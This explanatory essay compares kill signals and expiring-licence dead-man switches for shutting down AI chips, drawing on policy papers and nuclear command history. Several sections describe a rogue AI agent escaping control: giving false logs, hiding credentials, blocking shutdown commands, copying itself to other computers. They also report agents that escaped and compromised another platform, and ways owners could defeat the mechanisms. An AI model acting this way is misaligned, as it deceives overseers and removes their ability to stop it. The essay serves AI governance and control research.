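# Kill signals and dead-man switches for shutting down AI chips

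## What the two designs are and how each can go wrong

Kill signals and dead-man switches are two ways of shutting down an AI chip from a distance. A kill signal is a command to stop, and the chip keeps running unless it receives one. A chip with a dead-man switch runs only while it keeps receiving permission, and it stops when the last permission expires. The name comes from the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

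Interest in these designs comes largely from two worries. The more immediate one is smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives an estimate that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. The other is that an AI system may turn out to be dangerous after the chips that can run it have spread around the world. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, imagines a leading laboratory finding that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. In either case, a government might want to shut down certain chips and might not know where they are.

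An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so a mechanism confined to them would not affect phones or cars. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its parts, and the chipmaker can usually replace it with an update. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

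Both designs need signed messages, because otherwise anyone could shut a chip down or keep a stolen one running. Whoever holds the signing keys has the authority to stop the chip or let it run. That might be the chipmaker, a regulator, or several governments that have to sign together.

For AI chips, the usual dead-man switch is an expiring licence, a signed permission to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of computing. Researchers also call this offline licensing. The chip does not have to be on the internet, since its owner can carry messages back and forth. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that the owner of isolated chips could email the regulator to ask for licences. The chip also does not have to shut down completely when its licence expires. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a scheme from the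 RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its computing performance.

### What happens when no message arrives

Suppose that the signatures work, nobody has tampered with the chip, and the authority has decided whether the chip should run or stop. The outcome then depends on that decision and on whether the authority's message reaches the chip.

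| | The authority's message arrives | No message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority wants the chip to run** | Both designs: the chip runs | Kill signal: the chip runs. Dead-man switch: the chip stops (a false stop) |
| **The authority wants the chip to stop** | Both designs: the chip stops | Kill signal: the chip runs (a missed stop). Dead-man switch: the chip stops |

The two designs differ only in what a chip does when contact fails. With a kill signal, the chip keeps running, which risks a missed stop, where the chip runs although the authority wants it stopped. With a dead-man switch, the chip stops, which risks a false stop, where the chip is off although the authority wants it running. No chip design can remove both risks, because a chip that receives nothing has no information about what the authority wants and must still either run or stop.

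The table simplifies two things. An authority that uses a kill signal doesn't need to send anything while it is content for the chip to run, so in practice "run" and "no message" usually go together. An authority that uses licences doesn't need to send an order to stop. It can decline to renew, and the chip stops when the current licence runs out. So where the right-hand column says "stops" for the dead-man switch, the chip may keep running for as long as one whole licence first.

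Messages from the authority can stop because a cable breaks, a server crashes, the office that signs licences closes for a week, or the authority loses its keys. People can also cut them off on purpose. Under a kill signal, an operator who wants to escape the authority can unplug the network. That doesn't help the operator under a dead-man switch, but a saboteur who wants to halt somebody else's chips may only need to cut the line and wait.

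Petrie's 2025 design uses what the paper calls a "deadman's switch" because, Petrie argues, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. That seems right for those chips, and the problem seems hard to solve. The argument is much weaker for a chip in a data centre at a known address, where the authority could also send an inspector or have the power turned off.

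### A fleet of 100,000 chips and a cable cut at noon

An example fleet has 100,000 AI chips, of which 99,000 are in known data centres and 1,000 were diverted from their lawful buyers to unknown places. The size is realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of what a developer might use to train a leading model.

For simplicity, suppose all 99,000 known chips connect to the authority through one cable. Under the licence design, each chip receives a one-day licence at 6 a.m. every day. At noon on Monday a digger cuts the cable, and a crew repairs it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

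If the authority wants the chips to run, the kill-signal fleet is unaffected. The licensed fleet runs until six on Tuesday morning, when 99,000 chips stop for three hours. The loss is 297,000 chip-hours, not counting the time it takes to restart interrupted work. If the crew had finished at five, the loss would have been zero.

Now suppose that at one o'clock on Monday, an hour after the cut, the authority decides that every chip must stop. It sends a kill signal, but the 99,000 chips run for another 20 hours, until the repair lets the command through. Under the licence design, the authority withholds Tuesday's licences and the chips stop at six in the morning, after 17 more hours. That is only three hours sooner, but the licences also limit how long the chips can keep running. If the cable stayed broken for a month, whether by accident or because the operator had cut it deliberately, the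 kill signal would fail for the whole month, but the licences would still run out at six on Tuesday.

With the cable intact, the ranking reverses. The kill signal stops the 99,000 chips almost immediately, at one o'clock, while the licensed chips run for 17 hours because the authority has already granted them permission and, in this simple version, cannot revoke it.

A kill signal probably never reaches the 1,000 diverted chips, with or without the cable, because nobody knows where to send it. Licences stop these chips within a day, but only if the authority knows which ones are missing and refuses to license them. Petrie pointed out in the 2024 paper that a smuggler would have to keep making false applications to the authority, and that an inspection that found chips missing would let the authority end their licences. An authority that never inspects could go on licensing diverted chips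 for years.

Most of the argument for a dead-man switch therefore comes from 1,000 chips, or 1% of the fleet, while most of the risk of false stops comes from the other 99%. Whether the switch is worth using depends on how much harm those 1,000 chips could do and how often the rest lose contact for longer than a licence lasts.

### The same choice in industrial safety

Kill signals and dead-man switches follow two designs that engineers have long used to shut down factories and refineries. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. In an "energise to trip" system, the shutdown circuit normally carries no current, and the machine stops when current flows. A kill signal works this way, with a message in place of the current. In a "de-energise to trip" system, current normally flows, and the machine stops when the current is lost. A dead-man switch works this way, stopping the chip when an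 expected message fails to arrive.

The fuel valve of a furnace is a typical de-energise-to-trip device. A spring pushes the valve shut and an electric coil holds it open, so a broken wire cuts off the fuel. Systems that flood a room with gas to put out a fire usually need power to release the gas, so that a broken wire doesn't release it onto the people working there. The wire is equally likely to break in either system, but acting for no reason, which plant operators call a nuisance trip, does more harm in the second.

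A broken wire in a de-energise-to-trip circuit stops the machine, so people notice the fault, but in an energise-to-trip circuit the same fault can go unnoticed for months, until someone needs the shutdown. Engineers deal with this by passing a small test current through the wire and raising an alarm if the current stops. An authority with a kill signal would need something similar, such as a regular message that each chip must answer. The authority would then know when it had lost contact with a chip, but this check would not stop the chip.

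People often describe de-energise-to-trip systems as fail-safe, meaning that a failure leaves them in the state that does the least harm. An airliner's flight-control computers must instead keep operating through a failure, because they cannot be switched off safely in mid-air. It is not obvious which property is better for an AI chip. Stopping the chip is safe if the danger lies in what it computes, but may cause harm if a hospital depends on it.

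A chip with an expiring licence keeps running after it loses contact until the licence expires, then stops. Petrie recommends in the 2025 paper that licences stay valid for a fairly long period, such as days, to allow time to restore contact by another route. The chip stops in this way only when the fault is lost contact. If the licence-checking circuit breaks and always reports a valid licence, the chip keeps running, and the dead-man switch has failed in the unsafe direction.

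### Where the idea came from

In October 2023, the US Department of Commerce asked for technical ideas to support the export controls it administers. Chip licensing entered the policy debate in January 2024, in two reports. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote one for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (CNAS, 2024). It was announced on 8 January. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND wrote the other. Petrie (2024) credits both groups with proposing offline licensing.

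CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware was valid and current and, where the rules required one, that the chip held an up-to-date operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from working. The report compared the licence to the product key that unlocks paid software. It proposed using the licence to disable a chip if its owner turned out to have acquired it in breach of an export agreement, or if a user refused a legally required check on what the chip was doing.

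CNAS acknowledged that commercial security features usually don't have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close this gap. Three months later, Petrie argued for a weaker version that could be ready sooner, a firmware update that might reach existing chips within a year.

### Whether any chip on sale does this

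As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented an AI chip on sale that stops when a licence expires. The best scholarly evidence is Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. It put built-in off-switches in the tier "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The survey relied on published work, so it would have missed a prototype that a chipmaker had not disclosed. It also took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

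That rating is consistent with the CNAS report's remark that some businesses already use hardware operating licences, because the two concern different things. The usual commercial example is Intel On Demand, which, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Selling an optional extra this way is much easier than stopping a whole AI chip against its owner's will.

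A product and a bill from 2026 are less closely related to shutting down AI chips than they sound. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026) describes Nvidia's Sentry, which quarantines AI agents (programs that act on their own) but does not control who may run the chip. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill on shutting down AI models.

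Kill signals are harder to rule out in existing chips than expiring licences. An enforced licence could hardly stay secret, because every owner would have to keep renewing it, but a kill signal that nobody has ever sent would leave no such trace. Sharma wrote in *Kill switch*, a newspaper opinion column from November 2026, that chips on general sale usually have no kill switch, and that there was no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had disabled chips remotely over an export violation. Sharma also noted that manufacturers disclose little on the subject, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence.

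## Which emergencies leave a chip out of reach

A kill signal and an expiring licence work well in different emergencies, so anyone designing a shutdown mechanism has to start by listing the emergencies it must handle. Most fall into six situations: a cooperative site, an owner who refuses, chips in unknown places, a lost link, an AI system that controls the network, and an authority that fails. The examples again use the 100,000-chip fleet with one-day licences.

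### A cooperative site with a working link

A kill signal and a dead-man switch both work here, though the operator could usually stop the chips without either. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says that stopping AI in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", for example by pulling a plug or blocking internet access.

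Stopping a system spread over many buildings is harder. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point. OpenAI has been building its own emergency shutdown mechanism since its agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It wants shutdown procedures for severe problems to run automatically.

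A kill signal in the chips would give an outside authority a similar tool. With a working link, it is faster than waiting for licences to expire, so a dead-man switch is needed only for emergencies in which the signal can't reach the chips.

### An owner who refuses

Suppose a company in a known building decides to keep its chips running against the authority's orders. It can defeat a kill signal by unplugging the network before the authority sends the command. A kill signal may therefore still work against an owner caught by surprise, but it does little against one who planned to refuse.

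Unplugging licensed chips doesn't defeat the licences, so an owner would have to break the mechanism itself. Petrie designed the 2025 mechanism mainly to resist a secret group that has perhaps a billion dollars and tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is harder, and Petrie treats it as the more ambitious goal.

Licences also change who has to go to court. If an owner has blocked a kill signal, the authority must get a court order or send the police while the chips are still running. An owner who has lost a licence must persuade a court to restore it while the chips are off. That helps the authority in an emergency, but a wrongly accused owner cannot use the chips until the case ends.

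### Cutting the electricity instead

For chips at a known address, the authority could try to cut the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US officials could do this to an AI system that had escaped human control. It ranks cutting the power last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

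| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor what the AI system does | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
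| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the data centre | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the data centre from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI system uses computers outside the US |

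Officials would need the sixth rung only if the others had failed, which Colgan and colleagues say could happen in four ways. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might be unable to. The AI system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing those people, so Colgan and colleagues don't treat the combination as mere bad luck.

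Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. An AI agent might copy itself elsewhere during the case, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The white paper's five failure modes include difficulty finding where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would apply it. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

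The white paper covers only the United States and considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. It is therefore better evidence about the speed of a lawful order than about whether anyone could shut the system down at all.

Backup power would remain a physical obstacle even if the law changed. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. These are probably two of the three events that Wharton (2026) lists in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* for PJM, which operates the grid serving Virginia and other eastern states. The three took place on 10 July 2024, 17 February 2025 and 22 July 2026.

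In July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in an area full of data centres. A series of brief disturbances followed, and 60 data centres switched to backup power, Data Center Dynamics reported in *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid. The American Public Power Association reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, found that the data centres' own controls had disconnected this load to protect their machines, and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

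The July 2026 event was the largest PJM has seen. A fault on one line at 7:56 a.m. led data centres to move about 3,800 megawatts to backup power.

Nobody was trying to shut these data centres down, and the events don't show how long the sites could have lasted without the grid. But a utility that cuts the power to a data centre can't assume that its chips will stop running. An expired licence stops a chip whether it runs on grid or generator power.

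### Chips in unknown places

Petrie argues for a dead-man switch because no "off" signal reliably reaches chips that are in unknown places, shielded, and offline. The argument depends on all three conditions. An authority can't send an inspector to a chip it can't locate, or a network command to a chip with no internet connection. A radio broadcast requires neither a known location nor an internet connection, but metal shielding would block it even if the chip had a receiver. If one of the conditions doesn't hold, a kill signal might get through.

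Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 diverted chips end up with people who rent them out over the internet, and that these chips regularly fetch commands from the authority. The other 600 sit in a shielded hall with no connection. A kill signal would stop the 400, but the 600 would go on supplying about 5.3 million chip-hours a year. The authority may also want to stop those 600 most, since their owners have gone to some trouble to hide them.

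With one-day licences, 1,000 stolen chips can do at most 24,000 chip-hours of work after the authority identifies them and stops renewing their licences. In Petrie's 2025 design, each chip contains many security blocks, small circuits that check for a valid licence before letting nearby logic work. Each block generates a nonce, a number used once, and accepts only a licence issued for that nonce, so a smuggler can't copy a licence from a lawful chip to a stolen one.

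However, the chip's owner usually relays the nonce. A buyer who had secretly resold some chips could collect the nonces from those chips and submit them as if it still had the chips. A valid request is evidence that a chip exists and that someone wants to use it, but not of where the chip is, so the authority still needs inspections.

Researchers recommend licences most often for this situation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest them for exports to countries where the risk of theft or illegal re-export is high. In a 2024 paper on a firmware version, Petrie adds that licensing might give chipmakers a commercial reason to agree, by letting them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude.

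### A link lost to disaster or war

An earthquake or a war, like the digger in the earlier example, can cut off chips that the authority wants to keep running. The kill-signal fleet would again keep running and the licensed fleet would stop, but repairs might take months instead of hours. Longer licences would keep chips running through longer outages, though they would also make them slower to stop in the other situations.

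Petrie proposes to keep licences flowing during an outage by satellite, or by carrying storage devices to and from the site. The nonces take up about 10 kilobytes, apparently per chip, so the 99,000 known chips would need to send out about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. A courier could plausibly serve a few large data centres this way, but serving hundreds of small sites in a war zone would be much harder.

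Disasters often cut the power too, and a longer licence doesn't help with that. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance stored in a security block starts at zero every time the chip powers on. If a chip receives a five-day licence on Monday and loses power for a minute on Tuesday, it can't work again until a new licence arrives. The restart would probably also produce new nonces, in which case any licences a courier was already fetching would no longer work. Batteries and generators would prevent these false stops at many data centres, though they also make it hard to stop a rogue AI system.

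In the 2024 event, a single failed part on a power line led 60 data centres to react at the same time. Sites that get their licences from the same office over the same network would also share a weak point, so a designer shouldn't treat false stops at different sites as independent.

### An AI system that controls the network

An AI system might control part of the network that carries the authority's messages, or hold credentials that let it interfere with them. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of this in tests where AI agents have obtained and used accounts and credentials their operators did not know about.

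A kill signal fails if it has to pass through a machine that the AI system controls and the system doesn't forward it. If the chips need a current licence to run, blocking messages makes them stop when the licence expires. The AI system depends on the licensing authority to keep signing licences, so the weak point becomes the authority's decision to renew.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading AI model and adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs in a data centre that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks it gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false logs so that nothing seems wrong. The developer of the original model has no control over the agent or its hardware.

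A kill signal could stop these chips if it took a route the agent didn't control. Licences could also stop them, by the following morning. But neither design detects the problem, and the authority would have no reason to use either for those several weeks, since the firm was a verified customer and its records looked normal. Once somebody detects the problem, the kill signal is faster if it arrives, but the licence is more certain to work.

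Stopping the chips may also come too late. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The same is true of both chip designs unless they also cover the computers the agent moves to. That would be difficult because running a model takes far less computing than training it, and many smaller sites can run one.

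The agent might not need to move its model at all. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in an article carried by the Arizona Daily Star that the program that turns a model into an agent may be only 20 to 30 lines of code. If one company's model stops, the program can switch to another company's. An order that stopped only the first company's chips would leave the agent with plenty of other models to use.

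### An authority that fails

The authority itself can fail through destruction, capture or deception, and a dead-man switch handles these differently.

If an attack destroys the authority and all its keys, nobody can send a kill signal, so chips that stop only on that signal run indefinitely. Chips that need a current licence to run all stop by the next morning, including the 99,000 lawful ones. Petrie warns that they would be permanently disabled, since no one could ever sign another licence, and recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. A total stop would be a disaster after an ordinary fire, but people might welcome it if a rogue AI system had destroyed the authority.

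Capture means someone hostile controls the decisions. With a kill signal, the captor can stop every chip the signal reaches, or withhold it. With licences, the captor can keep all the chips running or shut them all down within a day. A thief who copied the signing keys would have much the same power. A country that depends on chips licensed abroad may see little difference between a captured authority and a foreign government that has become an enemy.

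Petrie's 2025 paper does not cover how the authority should decide. If several parties have to sign together, a captor must control more of them to keep the chips running, but any party whose signature is essential can also stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

Both designs fail if the authority is deceived, because an authority that wrongly believes all is well will not send a kill signal and will sign the next licence. Licensing gives officials a regular occasion to reconsider, but this helps only if a person looks at the request.

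### What automatic renewal changes

There are too many licences for people to sign one at a time. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Even one daily licence per block for the 99,000 known chips would require 99 million signatures a day. Computers have to do the signing, and the designer has to decide whether a person must approve anything first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development worldwide, allows renewal either "digitally or through human-mediated workflows".

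If the authority's server signs every valid request unless someone tells it not to, the chips still stop when they lose their link to the server. The dead-man switch therefore still works if a cable is cut or a smuggler can't submit requests. But if the officials are dead, deceived or unable to agree, the server keeps issuing licences and the chips keep running until someone intervenes.

If renewal is automatic, stopping the chips requires a kill signal to the authority's own server. Delivering that signal is much easier than delivering one to 99,000 chips, because the authority owns the server and knows where it is. It can still fail if an AI system controls the server, or if nobody gives the order. The difference between automatic renewal and renewal that needs officials' approval is clearest in Colgan and colleagues' fourth problem, disagreement about whether humans have lost control.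 While the officials argue, the chips keep running if renewal is automatic but stop if it needs their approval.

As a compromise, officials could approve a list of chips every week, and the server could sign daily licences only for chips on the current list. The chips would then stop if officials did nothing for a week. But if officials merely forgot, the fleet would lose about 2.4 million chip-hours for each day the known chips stood idle. That loss gives operators and officials a reason to prefer fully automatic renewal, even though it would remove the protection of having chips stop when the authority cannot act.

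The table below assumes one-day licences, a person who approves each renewal, and chips that nobody has tampered with. The authority wants the chips to stop in every row except two. If the link is lost, it wants them to run, and if the authority has been destroyed, the lawful chips should run.

| Situation | Kill signal | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative site, working link** | Chips stop almost at once | Chips stop within a day |
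| **Owner refuses** | Missed stop if the owner blocks the signal in time | Chips stop within a day |
| **Chips in unknown places** | Missed stop if they are shielded and offline; chips on the internet may stop | Chips stop within a day once the authority identifies them and refuses renewal; otherwise a missed stop |
| **Link lost to disaster or war** | Chips keep running | False stop when the licence expires, or sooner if the chips restart |
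| **AI system controls the network or credentials** | Missed stop if the AI system blocks the command | Chips stop within a day if the authority refuses renewal; missed stop if nobody notices the problem |
| **Authority fails** | Destroyed: chips run and nobody can stop them. Captured: the captor decides for every chip the signal reaches. Deceived: missed stop | Destroyed: false stop of the whole fleet. Captured: the captor decides for every chip. Deceived: missed stop |

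## Deciding what lost contact should do: nuclear weapon locks and the Soviet Dead Hand

Long before anyone asked what an AI chip should do when it loses contact with its controllers, nuclear planners had to decide this for weapons. They wanted a warhead to detonate when ordered and at no other time, and it is hard to achieve both. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), an essay by a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy on Britain's nuclear command system, includes both goals in one requirement. Writers on nuclear command often call this the always/never problem.

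The "always" and "never" halves conflict when contact fails. If a weapon needs a message before it will work, an enemy can disarm it by destroying the sender, but if it needs no message, a thief or a rogue officer can use it. A weapon that fails when ordered resembles a false stop in a chip, and one that works without an order resembles a missed stop. The best-known American device protects the "never" half, and the best-known Soviet one protects the "always" half.

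### Code locks on American weapons

By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them in the hands of allied forces. Only the president could lawfully authorise their use, but the law could not physically stop anyone else from using them. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes Congress's wish for firmer control over weapons in allied hands and the worry that Soviet troops might overrun weapons near the front. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, worked from public documents and never had a security clearance.

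On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order is the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), and it came with an analysis by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
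2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Fully achieving the fourth aim would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

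These locks are permissive action links, or PALs. In the version Wiesner described for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, an electromechanical lock had to receive a preset number before the weapon could work. A higher headquarters could keep the number and send it with the order to fire, and the American custodian would then enter it. Bombs that were hard to refit would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which they could not be armed.

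How a modern PAL blocks the weapon is secret. Bellovin's best guess is that it interrupts the path that carries high voltage to the detonators, inside a tamper-resistant skin. Bellovin also infers that the lock should block a path every detonation must use, and that the device should not contain the secret that opens it, so that a thief can't learn the code by taking the device apart.

A weapon with a code lock starts out unusable and stays that way without its code. The lock therefore doesn't need to detect a dead line, and nothing in the weapon changes when the line goes dead.

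Recent codes have only six or twelve digits. A thief who tried a different six-digit code every ten seconds would try all one million in under four months. To prevent this, the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. If the limit were ten, the thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

American commanders strongly opposed the locks at first, partly because they resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and partly because they feared that locks would make weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the hardware was too simple to reduce reliability. The harder problem was getting the number that opened a lock to the right person in time. Wiesner suggested that in an emergency, headquarters could release the numbers to the custodians in the field, which would restore the readiness, and the level of control, that existed before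 the locks. Releasing the numbers would therefore shift the priority from preventing unauthorized use ("never") to making sure the weapons could be used when ordered ("always").

According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because locked weapons could go closer to the front without the risk that Soviet forces would capture and use them. Wiesner expected the full installation programme to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964, but Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

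### The dispute over eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range nuclear missile kept in silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on locks until a feasibility study was ready. Minuteman eventually got a launch lock, but people dispute what its code was.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 according to the National Park Service, publicly raised the issue of the missiles' locks in February 2004. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) begins with Blair asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the locks. Blair (2015) repeats his claim that until 1977 the panel that unlocked the missiles had to be set to 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used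 a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

Blair answered with the Air Force's own technical manuals. A manual in force in June 1973 showed eight small dials on the unlocking panel and instructed crews to keep them at zero "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included a step for turning the switch that unlocked the missiles, but none for entering a code. A manual from March 1978 included a step for entering the code.

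The change came about because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. In return, it planned to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on watch. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so a technical barrier had to make up for it. Blair quotes the command's official history for 1977, which describes removing the unlocking code from the launch centre and sending it to the crew only with an authorised launch order.

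This is good evidence for Blair's main point. The 1973 manual confirms the zeros in peacetime. Blair's claim that the dials stayed at zero during a launch depends on his own experience and on the step missing from the checklist. Even if he were wrong about the digits, the official history shows that the code was already in the launch centre before 1977, so crews didn't need to receive it.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused two kinds of lock. A PAL is part of the weapon, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled the launch vehicle. Someone who removed a warhead from its missile would have bypassed the panel but not a PAL. The objection is correct, so the zeros are not evidence that the locks in Europe were useless. But the zeros didn't surprise Bellovin, because the Pentagon worried greatly that a malfunctioning lock would prevent a launch.

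Leaving missiles easy to launch had its own dangers. Blair quotes a 1962 manual warning that after one type of fault, a single further error or malfunction would start a missile's countdown. Crews could block the launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, the remaining option was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it fell in and crushed the missile when the lid opened.

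### The Soviet Dead Hand, step by step

The Soviet Union was less interested in locks. Bellovin reports that the United States offered it the technology in 1971 and Soviet officials declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They worried more about decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces before they can order retaliation. American planners had the same fear. According to Blair (2014), declassified US studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill US leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders.

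The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and is often called the Dead Hand. Its purpose was to make sure that the country's missiles could still launch if nobody in Moscow was left to give the order. In the version that most accounts describe, it worked in five steps:

1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the leadership gave permission in advance. The historian David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*, calls this the "permission sanction". Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with the former Soviet official Vitalii Kataev, describes it as unblocking a "no-fire mechanism". Until then, the sensors could not trigger a launch.
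2. **Sensors.** Instruments looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, including light, radiation, pressure and ground shock.
3. **The check for contact.** The system tested whether it could still reach the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces. As IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes it, if the link was working and no further sign of attack came for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.
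4. **The bunker crew.** If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground.
5. **The command rockets.** The officers could launch special rockets that carried radio transmitters. In flight, these would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles, without using cables or headquarters that the attack might have destroyed.

Silence alone was not supposed to cause a launch. A cut cable would satisfy the third condition and an earthquake might satisfy the second, but a launch also needed prior permission. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile force's control systems. John Hines asked him whether an earthquake could set the system off. Korobushin answered that the system was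 off and would be activated only during a crisis.

That safeguard depends on crises being short. Kataev, who was also in the room, said that his department in the Communist Party's Central Committee had considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and had kept someone on duty every night. The interview doesn't show that Perimeter was switched on in those years, but if leaders had activated it for as long as they felt threatened, it might have stayed on for years. The other conditions are also less independent than they look, because one large explosion could both shake the ground and cut the lines to Moscow.

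A leader might nevertheless have found the system calming. Korobushin said that Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but that radar could not confirm the attack until about 14 minutes before. A leader who expected to die in the attack would have had to decide in those minutes whether to retaliate. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait, because retaliation no longer required them to survive. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, probably meant this when he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military" (quoted in an article excerpted in the History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*).

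### How automatic was it?

Participants disagree about the fourth step. Korobushin told Hines that the system would launch every remaining missile without anyone needing to push a button. He spoke of it as already in place.

Nine months later Hines asked Viktor Surikov the same question. Surikov was a missile engineer who said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. According to the record in Hines and colleagues, two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Surikov said that the trigger "was never realized" and that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed.

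It is hard to see how both men could be right, and the records, which are summaries the interviewers prepared from notes, don't settle the matter. Hines worked for a Pentagon contractor, whose study the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, made public in 2009 (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Korobushin may have described a design as though it were a working system, perhaps to impress an American visitor. Surikov may have known only what happened to his own version.

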